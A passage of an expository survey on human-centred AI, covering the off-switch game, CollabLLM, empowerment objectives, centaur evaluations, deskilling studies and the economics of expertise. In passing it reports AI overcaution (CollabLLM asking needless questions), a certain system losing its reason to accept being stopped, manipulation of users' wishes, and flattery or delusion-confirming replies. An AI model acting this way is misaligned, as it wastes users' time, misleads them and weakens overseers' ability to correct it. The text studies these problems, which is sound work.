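E[ Σ *γ*ᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ; *θ*) ]

where *s* is the state of the world at time *t*, *a* is the person's action and *b* the system's. The number *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less, and *θ* stands for what she wants. The system starts with a range of possible values for *θ* and revises their probabilities as it observes her behaviour.

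Suppose a translator's AI assistant assigns equal probability to her wanting exact or fluent wording. She changes one of its smooth sentences back to a clumsy but literal one. If she would do this 80 per cent of the time when she wanted exactness and 20 per cent of the time when she wanted fluency, the probability that she wants exactness rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The assistant can then translate the next sentence more literally without asking.

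Uncertainty about what the user wants also gives the system a reason to accept being stopped. An action might be worth 3 if she wants it and −6 if she doesn't, with a 0.8 probability that she does. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If she can veto the action and always decides correctly, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, because she blocks the action only when it would do harm. A system that shares her reward therefore gains 1.2 by letting her decide. Researchers study this situation as the off-switch game.

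The advantage disappears when the system becomes certain about what she wants, even if it is wrong. It also depends on her judgement. In this example, the system would do better by acting without her if she made the wrong choice, in either direction, more than a third of the time. A developer who wants people to keep control regardless has to add that as a rule, because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

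The system also needs a theory of how people's behaviour reveals what they want. A tired translator may accept sentences without reading them, and an assistant that treats acceptance as approval will learn from sentences she never judged. Training on people's ratings has this weakness too. Ellis and colleagues regard such training as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person only provides information about the reward. They add that what people want may change over time, and that optimising for it can encourage manipulation. A system that can influence a person's wishes can earn a high reward by making them easier to satisfy.

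### Rewarding the whole conversation

Most developers who train on ratings reward a model for each answer by itself. A clarifying question looks like a poor answer, since it leaves the task undone, so the model learns to guess. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply for its expected effect on the finished conversation instead:

reward for a reply = E[ *R*\*(conversation so far + reply + possible continuations) ]

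The function *R*\* adds two scores. One measures success at the task, such as whether the final code passes its tests. The other measures the user's experience as a language model's rating of the interaction, from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user reads and writes.

Having real people continue every possible conversation would cost too much, so another language model simulates the user. It has a hidden goal, such as getting a particular article written, and responds as a person with that goal might. The program looks only a few turns ahead. In tests of one, two and three turns, two gave the best balance between better results and extra computation.

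In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes code that also makes everything lower-case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. CollabLLM first replies with a question about these choices. A reward based only on immediate success at the task gives both replies zero, because one contains wrong code and the other contains no code. The reward for the whole conversation scores the question much higher than the code.

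The researchers trained several versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares one of them with the original model and with the original model when it is instructed to ask questions.

| Measure, with simulated users | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the intended article (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
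| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Rated interactivity in writing documents (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Tokens (pieces of text) the model wrote per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Wu, Galley and colleagues report that task results improved by an average of 18.5 per cent over the better baseline. This is correct, but the absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points, since all the models solved few problems. Interactivity improved more, partly because the reward included it.

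The model also learned to ask needless questions. On a separate set of clear and ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the new model does better only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. Horvitz's rule offers a way to correct this, because how often a model should ask depends on how bad a needless question is compared with a wrong guess.

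The researchers then had 201 online workers write blog posts, stories or personal statements, each with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original model. They were also more likely to rate their document very highly (57 per cent, against 39 per cent). One participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of", which is close to Engelbart's ambition. Another complained of having to repeat information.

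Participants rated their own documents, and nobody wrote without AI, so the experiment doesn't measure how good the documents would seem to a reader or how much better people wrote with AI than they would have alone. The objective also gives mixed incentives for how much the person should contribute. It rewards engagement but penalises every word the person writes beyond a minimum, which is usually zero, and a finished article earns the same task score regardless of who thought of its contents.

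### Rewarding the person's influence

Empowerment, in its technical sense, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. An assistant that maximises it does not have to work out her goal, because it tries to make many goals reachable. Klyubin and colleagues defined the measure in 2005 for a single agent:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions, and *S*′ is the state of the world after them. *I* is the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, starting from the present state.

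Suppose a visitor can press any of four buttons in a lift. If each takes her to a different floor, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four take her to the ground floor, it is 0 bits. It is also 0 if the lift picks a floor at random whatever she presses, because her choice doesn't affect where she goes.

Calculating empowerment exactly quickly becomes impractical. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains that the number of action sequences grows as the number of actions to the power of the number of steps. Ten possible actions over six steps give a million sequences. Many researchers therefore use effective empowerment, which is the mutual information for what the person actually does instead of the maximum over everything she might do. Most of their experiments used simple grids or video games.

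Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that suggest code. A programmer can lose time when an assistant writes a long block and gets one assumption wrong, so they wanted the assistant to write the routine part and stop where she has a real choice. Their method, called Empower, uses programs that people have already written, and needs no ratings. From a random point in a program, a language model estimates how predictable the next piece of text is. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation for which

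−log *P*(continuation | text so far) < *η*

where *η* is a limit that the developer chooses. For example, suppose the limit corresponds to a probability of 0.8, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40. The first three together have a probability of 0.94, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.38. The assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

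In simulations where Google's Gemma model stood in for the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192 per cent over an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred Empower to a strong alternative. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31 per cent more often and deleted less of what they accepted. The study was small, but it suggests that programmers value an assistant that stops early.

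The method measures predictability as a stand-in for influence, but a person may still need to think about a predictable line. For example, programmers might usually store a patient's weight in kilograms, so the assistant would fill this in without pausing, even if one hospital's scales report pounds. Stopping where the text becomes uncertain preserves choices that programmers commonly make, but does little to help them notice one they usually overlook.

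Empowerment also has limitations. If someone rewires the lift so that every button leads to a different floor from the one on its label, the mutual information is still 2 bits, but a visitor who trusts the labels will always end up on the wrong floor. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) formally makes the related point that relabelling can leave the mutual information unchanged while a decoder's success rate falls to zero. Keeping options open can also conflict with finishing a task. A translator who sends the final manual to the printer gives up the power to change it, so an assistant designed only to preserve her future options would favour keeping the draft.

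An AI assistant that helps one person can reduce another's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives an example in which a bystander's actions lead to different outcomes without an assistant, but all lead to the same outcome once an assistant has learned to help somebody else. Similarly, an assistant that books every meeting room in an office for one manager would give her more options and leave her colleagues with no rooms to book.

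*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) responds with an objective that covers many people. It estimates how well each person could achieve each of their possible goals, combines these estimates into a measure of that person's power, then combines these measures across people and future times. This avoids the problem with the lift labels, because reaching the wrong floor no longer counts. But the designer has to supply a model of how people with different goals behave and decide how to weigh one person's power against another's. Training data cannot settle the second choice, which belongs to what the first section called the political version of human-centred AI.

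### Why testing AI alone favours replacement

Researchers who develop these methods also need tests that reward them. In machine learning, people usually call a problem solved when a system working alone beats a human baseline. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that this convention steers the whole field towards replacing people. Developers compete on published rankings and adjust their models to do well on them. If the tests involve only the AI system, models earn no points for working well with people, and a team that spends its time on that ability falls behind.

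Like rewards for single answers, tests without a human user favour guessing over asking a question, because nobody is there to reply. Most benchmarks also give no credit for explanations that help someone find a mistake, for adapting to a beginner, or for leaving a user better able to do the work alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which maximising an AI's accuracy on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

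In an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative work, using a language model as a sounding board, which commented on what people had written, helped non-experts come closer to the quality of experts. Using it as a ghostwriter harmed the work of experts, who stayed too close to its draft. A test that scores only the model's own draft can't detect this difference.

The best model for doing a task may not be the best one for helping with it. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati et al., 2026) had models either complete seven realistic work tasks themselves or write guidance for a weaker model doing them. Models' rankings in the two roles were only modestly related, and on five of the seven tasks the best model at doing the work was not the best at assisting. On three tasks the weaker model did better with no guidance than with any model's, and only one model's guidance helped on average. The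 experiment shows that doing and assisting are different abilities, but it does not show which model would help a person most, because both the model being helped and the judges were language models.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* reports on 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. Both a small Llama model and the much stronger GPT-4o made them more accurate. GPT-4o helped more, but its lead over the Llama model was smaller when people used the models than when the models worked alone. Comparing only the models' solo scores would therefore have overstated the benefit of choosing GPT-4o.

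The argument that benchmarks influence research is convincing, but their effect on jobs is harder to establish. Companies would have reasons to automate work even if every benchmark included people. Testing AI systems without people has also not stopped people from using them as assistants. Kulveit and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic classification labelled 52 per cent of tasks on its models as augmenting, up from 47 per cent in 2025. They object to researchers treating an AI system's solo performance as the only question worth asking, but they do not want to abolish solo tests, which are cheap and fast, and which a self-driving car obviously needs.

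### Centaur evaluations

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose that researchers make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The name comes from chess, where "centaur" has long meant a team of a human and a computer. Researchers designing such a test have to specify who takes part, what training they get, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They can also publish transcripts so that others can learn why some teams did better.

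Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the web page for the project, borrows a formula from economics to compare models:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

*Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the amount of computation, and *L* is the number of minutes of human time. Setting *K* to zero gives the person alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the AI alone. The slope of *f* with respect to *L* is how much one more minute of human work changes the team's performance.

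Suppose a person scores 55 alone in half an hour. Model X scores 70 alone and 74 with her, while model Y scores 60 alone and 82 with her. An ordinary benchmark ranks X first, but a centaur evaluation ranks Y first. Each minute of her time adds an average of 0.73 points to Y's solo score, compared with 0.13 for X.

But if she costs an employer more than 4 points are worth, the result for X is a good argument for leaving her out. A centaur evaluation can show either that a person's contribution is valuable or that it isn't. The choice of *L* matters too. If a ranking allows one minute of human time per task, the model that needs the least human help will probably rank first, and developers will have much the same incentive as before.

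*CentaurEval* (2025) applies the idea to programming, with 45 participants, five language models and 45 task templates. Models working alone completed 0.67 per cent of the tasks, and people working alone completed 18.89 per cent. Based on the figures for the three professional groups, people with full use of AI completed about 31 per cent, and they took 43 minutes on average instead of 46. This is synergy of about 12 percentage points by the definition in the previous section. However, the designers chose tasks that neither side could easily do alone, so the result shows that such tasks exist but does not show that they are common. A more capable model might solve many of them alone, and the designers would then need new ones.

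Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real problems from open-source software. Programmers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that works separately and reports back. In a fourth condition, the AI would work alone. Researchers would count the problems solved, check the quality of the code and record how often people were right to accept or override a suggestion. Studies need to measure outcomes and opinions separately. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark based on real freelance work, cites research in which giving feedback reduced people's trust in a system even if its accuracy improved.

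The main obstacle to testing models with people is the amount of skilled work it takes. Suppose people complete 31 per cent of tasks with one model and 36 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,400 attempts with each model. At 43 minutes per attempt, that is about 1,000 hours of skilled work per model. An automatic benchmark can compare the two models overnight. By the time the results of the human study are ready, the developers may have released newer models.

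*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a smaller test of 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour. Researchers would compare the time taken with an estimate of how long the same work would take without AI. Fifty hours of work is feasible, but according to the post, both people and AI are bad at such estimates. If researchers instead scored the 50 tasks as passed or failed, with a pass rate of about 31 per cent, the margin of error would be 13 percentage points either way. The test could then detect a large benefit but could not rank two similar models.

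People differ in ability, motivation and strategy, and especially in how well they work with AI. Having each participant use several models, in random order and on different tasks, removes some of this noise, because each person's results with one model can be compared with their results with the others. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest making the variation part of the test, by scoring how well a model adapts to different people.

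They propose three levels of testing to keep costs down. Every version of a model would take solo tests, promising designs would go on to tests with simulated users, and systems close to release would be tested with real people. Developers could most easily mislead themselves at the middle level, because simulated users probably show too little fatigue, bias, emotion and variety, which are often the reasons why help fails. A model that has learned to assist another language model may give advice that only a tireless reader can use. CollabLLM and Empower both did well with simulated users before their developers tested them with people, but neither study with people was designed to measure how much better people worked with the AI than without it.

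In the software test that Kulveit and colleagues propose, participants would solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after the session, so that researchers could see whether working with it had changed what participants could do alone. Almost none of the studies so far include this measure. One session is probably too short to show much, so researchers would have to follow the same people for months.

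## What AI assistance does to people's skills

Deskilling is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Several research teams have tested what people can do after AI assistance is taken away, though usually minutes later rather than months. Their results depend on distinguishing how well someone performs with a tool from what they can do without it, because the same assistance can improve one and weaken the other.

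If *H* is a person's unaided score, as in the formulas for synergy, then:

effect on skill = *H* after working with AI − *H* after working without it

Suppose two pupils both score 40 in a test. One practises with a chatbot, gets 90 on her exercises and later scores 55 in an exam she takes without it. The other practises alone, gets 60 on her exercises and scores 65 in the exam. The first pupil has improved by 15 points and may feel that the chatbot taught her a lot, but she would probably have improved by 25 without it.

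People who hand work over to an AI get less practice. They also make fewer mistakes of their own, so they get less feedback about what they have misunderstood. Reading a finished answer takes less effort than recalling or working one out, and that effort is a large part of how people learn.

### School mathematics

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how AI assistance affects learning among nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost, the study took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised without AI. Others used one of two tools built on GPT-4: GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions meant to protect learning. The students then took an exam without AI.

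During practice, students' grades were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI.

GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that this is not evidence that the tutor improved learning. Its users did more than twice as well on practice exercises but had no demonstrated advantage in the exam, so a school that judged the software by exercise grades would have greatly overestimated it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, which gave them little reason to use it differently.

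That experiment covered one school and an early model. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. Because nobody assigned these students to use AI, the study infers its effect by comparing problems more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised with unsupervised work. This evidence is less secure than an experiment's, but it covers millions of interactions in ordinary use.

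### Programmers learning a new library

Adults learning at work may behave differently from pupils. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a project supported by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. All knew the Python language, but none had used Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had only instructions and web search. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then, without AI, took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

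The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, or about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic's summary give the gap as 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 people in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

The screen recordings suggest why the group without AI learned more. The median programmer in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so correcting them taught the programmers material the quiz later tested. Within the AI group, people who typed the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it in, so typing apparently did not help unless they also thought about the code.

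Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
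| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked only about concepts took 2.5 minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But these groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so better programmers may have preferred to ask about concepts. They also received a flat fee and had no reason to remember Trio the next day. Shen and Tamkin did not test coding agents, but they expect them to cause a greater loss of skill because agents require even less from the user.

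### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 online participants. People in the AI groups worked through fraction or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had the solution to each fraction problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more questions to do alone, any of which they could skip.

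| Experiment | Solved after having AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after having AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could easily reach three with AI. This rule removed 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it. In the second experiment, they screened people beforehand with a short unaided test. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

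Participants received the same pay regardless of how well they did, so some may have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing the AI. That would still be a harm caused by the assistance, but it would not mean they had lost the ability to add fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting quick answers makes unaided work seem unusually slow, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. The experiments did not test either explanation directly.

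In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison may not show cause and effect, and they are right to, because participants who had AI but ignored it solved 89 per cent, far more than the group that never had it. These participants were probably better at fractions or more determined, which three easy questions at the start did not reveal.

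### Trials that found no harm, or a benefit

At least one trial found no evidence of lost skill. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants with less education did modestly better on a follow-up exercise if they had previously had access to AI, and there was no evidence of harm to either education group. The exercise came immediately afterwards and did not require people to apply the same skills to a new task, so the paper describes the benefit as carry-over rather than learning.

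*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also reports a trial by Franco and colleagues in which students with unrestricted AI scored 0.04 standard deviations above those without it in an unaided exam, and students with guided AI scored 0.12 below. Neither difference was statistically significant, although both AI groups had attempted fewer practice questions. The paper reports another trial, with ten sessions and 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17, in which AI raised performance during training by a very large 1.67 standard deviations but made no detectable difference on a test immediately afterwards. A week later, the learners who had used AI scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on one kind of task, but this difference was only marginally significant.

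Some trials found clear benefits. Gan and colleagues had 95 undergraduates study construction engineering from lecture slides, some with AI and some without. Those who followed a structured way of questioning the AI scored 0.86 standard deviations higher in an unaided test, while those who used it as they liked scored only 0.09 higher. In undergraduate physics, Kestin and colleagues found that a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate learning gains than an active-learning class.

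An AI tutor that outperforms lecture slides or a class may not outperform an equally well-designed course without AI. Guidance doesn't guarantee a good result either, as Franco's trial shows. But skills suffered most clearly in experiments where people could get complete answers on demand, and improved most clearly when people had to do part of the thinking themselves.

Longer use has produced less encouraging results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people were more accurate with AI, but the judgments they made before it helped them did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new cases straight after using AI declined from week to week. In a different study, Karny and colleagues found neither a later loss of skill nor a lasting benefit.

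### Experienced doctors

Most of these people were learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI can erode a skill that somebody has practised for decades. The study took place at four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then had it on or off depending on the date.

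In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations with the software off, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Such people are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without the software. Inattention harms a patient just as much as lost knowledge does, but it might be quicker to reverse.

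The study was observational, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But detection fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, which would also happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

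With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was 2.9 points higher than in examinations without it in the same period, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before they had it, though the drop could be due to chance. If AI made the doctors worse at working alone, trials that alternate days with and without it will overstate its benefit, but if the extra patients made them worse on all days, the 2.9-point gain is the fairer estimate.

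Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study of similar software by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings "a reassuring signal". The colonoscopy evidence therefore gives hospitals good reason to monitor their doctors' unaided performance, but it does not yet establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Handing over judgement

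People also ask AI what to believe, what matters and what to do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examine the risk that this gives people less control over their own lives. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering under this definition. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has satellite navigation.

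The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during a week in December 2025. Since they could not observe users' real values, they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower. Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

- **Distorted beliefs:** about 1 in 1,300 conversations, such as those in which the AI confirmed a delusion.
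- **Distorted value judgements:** about 1 in 2,100, in which a user systematically left moral judgements to the AI.
- **Distorted actions:** about 1 in 6,000, in which a user handed over many personal decisions.

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, if its users behaved like Claude's.

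Some users asked an AI for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and sent them almost unchanged, so they got no practice at saying what they felt. A few later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that an AI had actually distorted someone's actions appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the AI.

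Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's values or scripts, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Training on user ratings can reward flattery, and may therefore also encourage conversations that could disempower users. Among rated conversations, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings could explain this.

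All these figures depend on an AI's judgement of a subjective matter. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A single conversation also cannot show whether someone has become less able to decide for themselves. That would take a study like those of the students and programmers, with a comparison group and a decision made without AI.

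### Remedies and their costs

Giving hints instead of answers has the best evidence, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the tutor at random. Using it did not lower their students' marks during practice. At work, the drawback is more likely to be lost time. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the three approaches associated with high quiz scores took 13 to 23 per cent longer than full delegation. A programmer who spends four hours a week on unfamiliar tools would lose between half an hour and an hour by using those approaches for that work, and could still delegate the rest.

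Explanations can help if they address the user's own reasoning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people chose exercises for others. Contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with an alternative, improved the choices people made without AI immediately afterwards more than explanations of the AI's choice alone did.

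Another approach is to have people attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, had undergraduates do this with AI support, then followed them for seven weeks. Students who had to recall the material at intervals did better in the final test than those who directed their own study with AI. Because all the students made a first attempt, the experiment cannot show how much it helped. The groups also put different amounts of effort into practice, so recall may have worked partly by making students practise more.

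Bainbridge recommended regular practice without the machine, and the Polish doctors had plenty of it. After the software arrived, they did 47 per cent of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, unaided work alone is not enough to maintain skill. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can repeat the same mistake for months. A clinic could run the software on a recording afterwards and show her what she missed, though this would take some of her time and the patient might need a second examination.

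Rules that limit AI use help only if people follow them. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35 and 25 per cent of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, even though the second study gave a stricter warning. Liu and colleagues think that measures such as tutors that ask questions and limits on use will help only slightly while complete answers remain so easy to get. They want developers to train assistants to support people's long-term abilities, which would require testing how people perform without AI.

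Tests taken without AI can reveal who is still learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied competitive programmers, whose practice records show a pattern consistent with AI use, such as fewer attempts per solved problem. Among newer competitors who reached a major contest where AI is forbidden, those who had shifted further towards this pattern tended to do better. Yao's interpretation is that qualifying for the contest filtered out people who had let AI replace their practice. The result therefore cannot show that AI helps the average programmer, but it suggests that people with similar AI-assisted records can have very different skills.

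### The calculator argument

People often reply that losing a skill is harmless if the tool is always available. Few adults suffer from having forgotten long division, and they can spend the time they save on something more useful. The same is true of many of the tasks AI now does. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when an assistant can supply it.

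The argument is weaker when the tool makes mistakes and a person is supposed to notice them. Practising the skill is worthwhile if

*n* × *e* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *L* > *m*

Here *n* is the number of times she uses the tool in a year, *e* is the share of its answers that are wrong, and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error. Her chance of catching an error is *s*₁ with practice and *s*₀ without it, and *m* is the yearly cost of the practice.

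Suppose a nurse gives 5,000 doses a year with a device that gets one in 5,000 wrong. If she notices 80 per cent of errors when she is in practice and 30 per cent when she isn't, practice prevents one wrong dose every two years on average. At four hours of practice a year, each error prevented takes eight hours. That is time worth spending if a wrong dose could kill someone, but it would be absurd to spend it to prevent a mistake on a restaurant bill.

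A pocket calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, so *e* is close to zero. As AI becomes more reliable, the same will be true for more skills. But the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment lost most on finding errors, a skill that a supervisor needs while the tool is still unreliable. Practice also has little value if even a skilled person rarely notices the tool's mistakes. The employer then needs a better check than that person's approval.

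Some skills are also needed for learning others. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a pupil has to understand before she can learn algebra. An adult who forgets how to add fractions has already used them to learn algebra, but a child who never learns may be unable to tell whether an algebraic answer makes sense. With a calculator, she still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can read the question, choose the method and write out the working, so she can hand in the whole exercise without making any of those decisions.

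For personal judgement, having the tool always available can make matters worse. A person who sends her partner an AI-written apology every time they argue may stop working out what she thinks, which is what her partner wants to know.

At work, deskilling can also affect employers' later decisions about whether to keep people. Suppose a reviewer scores 80 alone, an AI scores 78, and the two together score 85. After two years of mostly approving the AI's answers, she scores 70 alone, and the two together score 78. A new test would show no synergy, and her employer could reasonably conclude that she adds nothing. The test would be accurate, but her way of working would have contributed to the result.

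## How AI changes the value of human work

A reviewer who keeps all her skill can still lose income if software lets many other people do her work. Her pay depends partly on how easily her employer could replace her with someone else, which her accuracy and exam marks don't measure. Economists therefore ask whether a technology makes people's knowledge more or less valuable.

### Tasks, expertise and pay

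Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. For example, a pharmacist checks prescriptions, counts tablets, advises customers and orders stock. A machine rarely takes over all of these tasks at once, so its effect on the pharmacist depends on which ones it takes over.

Most tasks require particular know-how, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call expertise in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). They distinguish it from broad skills such as leadership or dexterity, which are useful in many jobs and tend to keep their value. Expertise in welding or translating applies to a narrow range of work, so a new technology can quickly create or destroy its value. For example, data science was not listed as an occupation in US statistics until 2018, but by 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000.

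Expertise raises pay when it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards in the United States typically earn about $40,000 a year, and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of study and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. Schools can therefore fill a shortage of guards much faster than airports can fill a shortage of controllers.

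If a machine takes over tablet counting, a pharmacy needs fewer pharmacists for the same number of prescriptions. Those who remain spend more of their time on work that few people can do, and their pay may rise. If software instead checks the prescriptions and leaves the counting to staff, many more people can do the job, and it will probably pay less. David Autor and Neil Thompson have developed this point in separate work on expertise. It helps explain why Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI, including in their 2023 strike, because AI threatened the expertise that studios paid for.

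### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds by their effect on expertise and on labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and other capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same |
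| Capital-augmenting: machines do their existing tasks better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same |
| Automation: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot installs the cables | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers take on tasks that used to need other people's expertise | A technician measures blood oxygen with a clip-on sensor, without a blood test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for those who did the task before | Up or down |
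| New-task-creating: workers do things nobody did before | Electricians install fibre-optic networks and lights that respond to people in the room | Up | Up |

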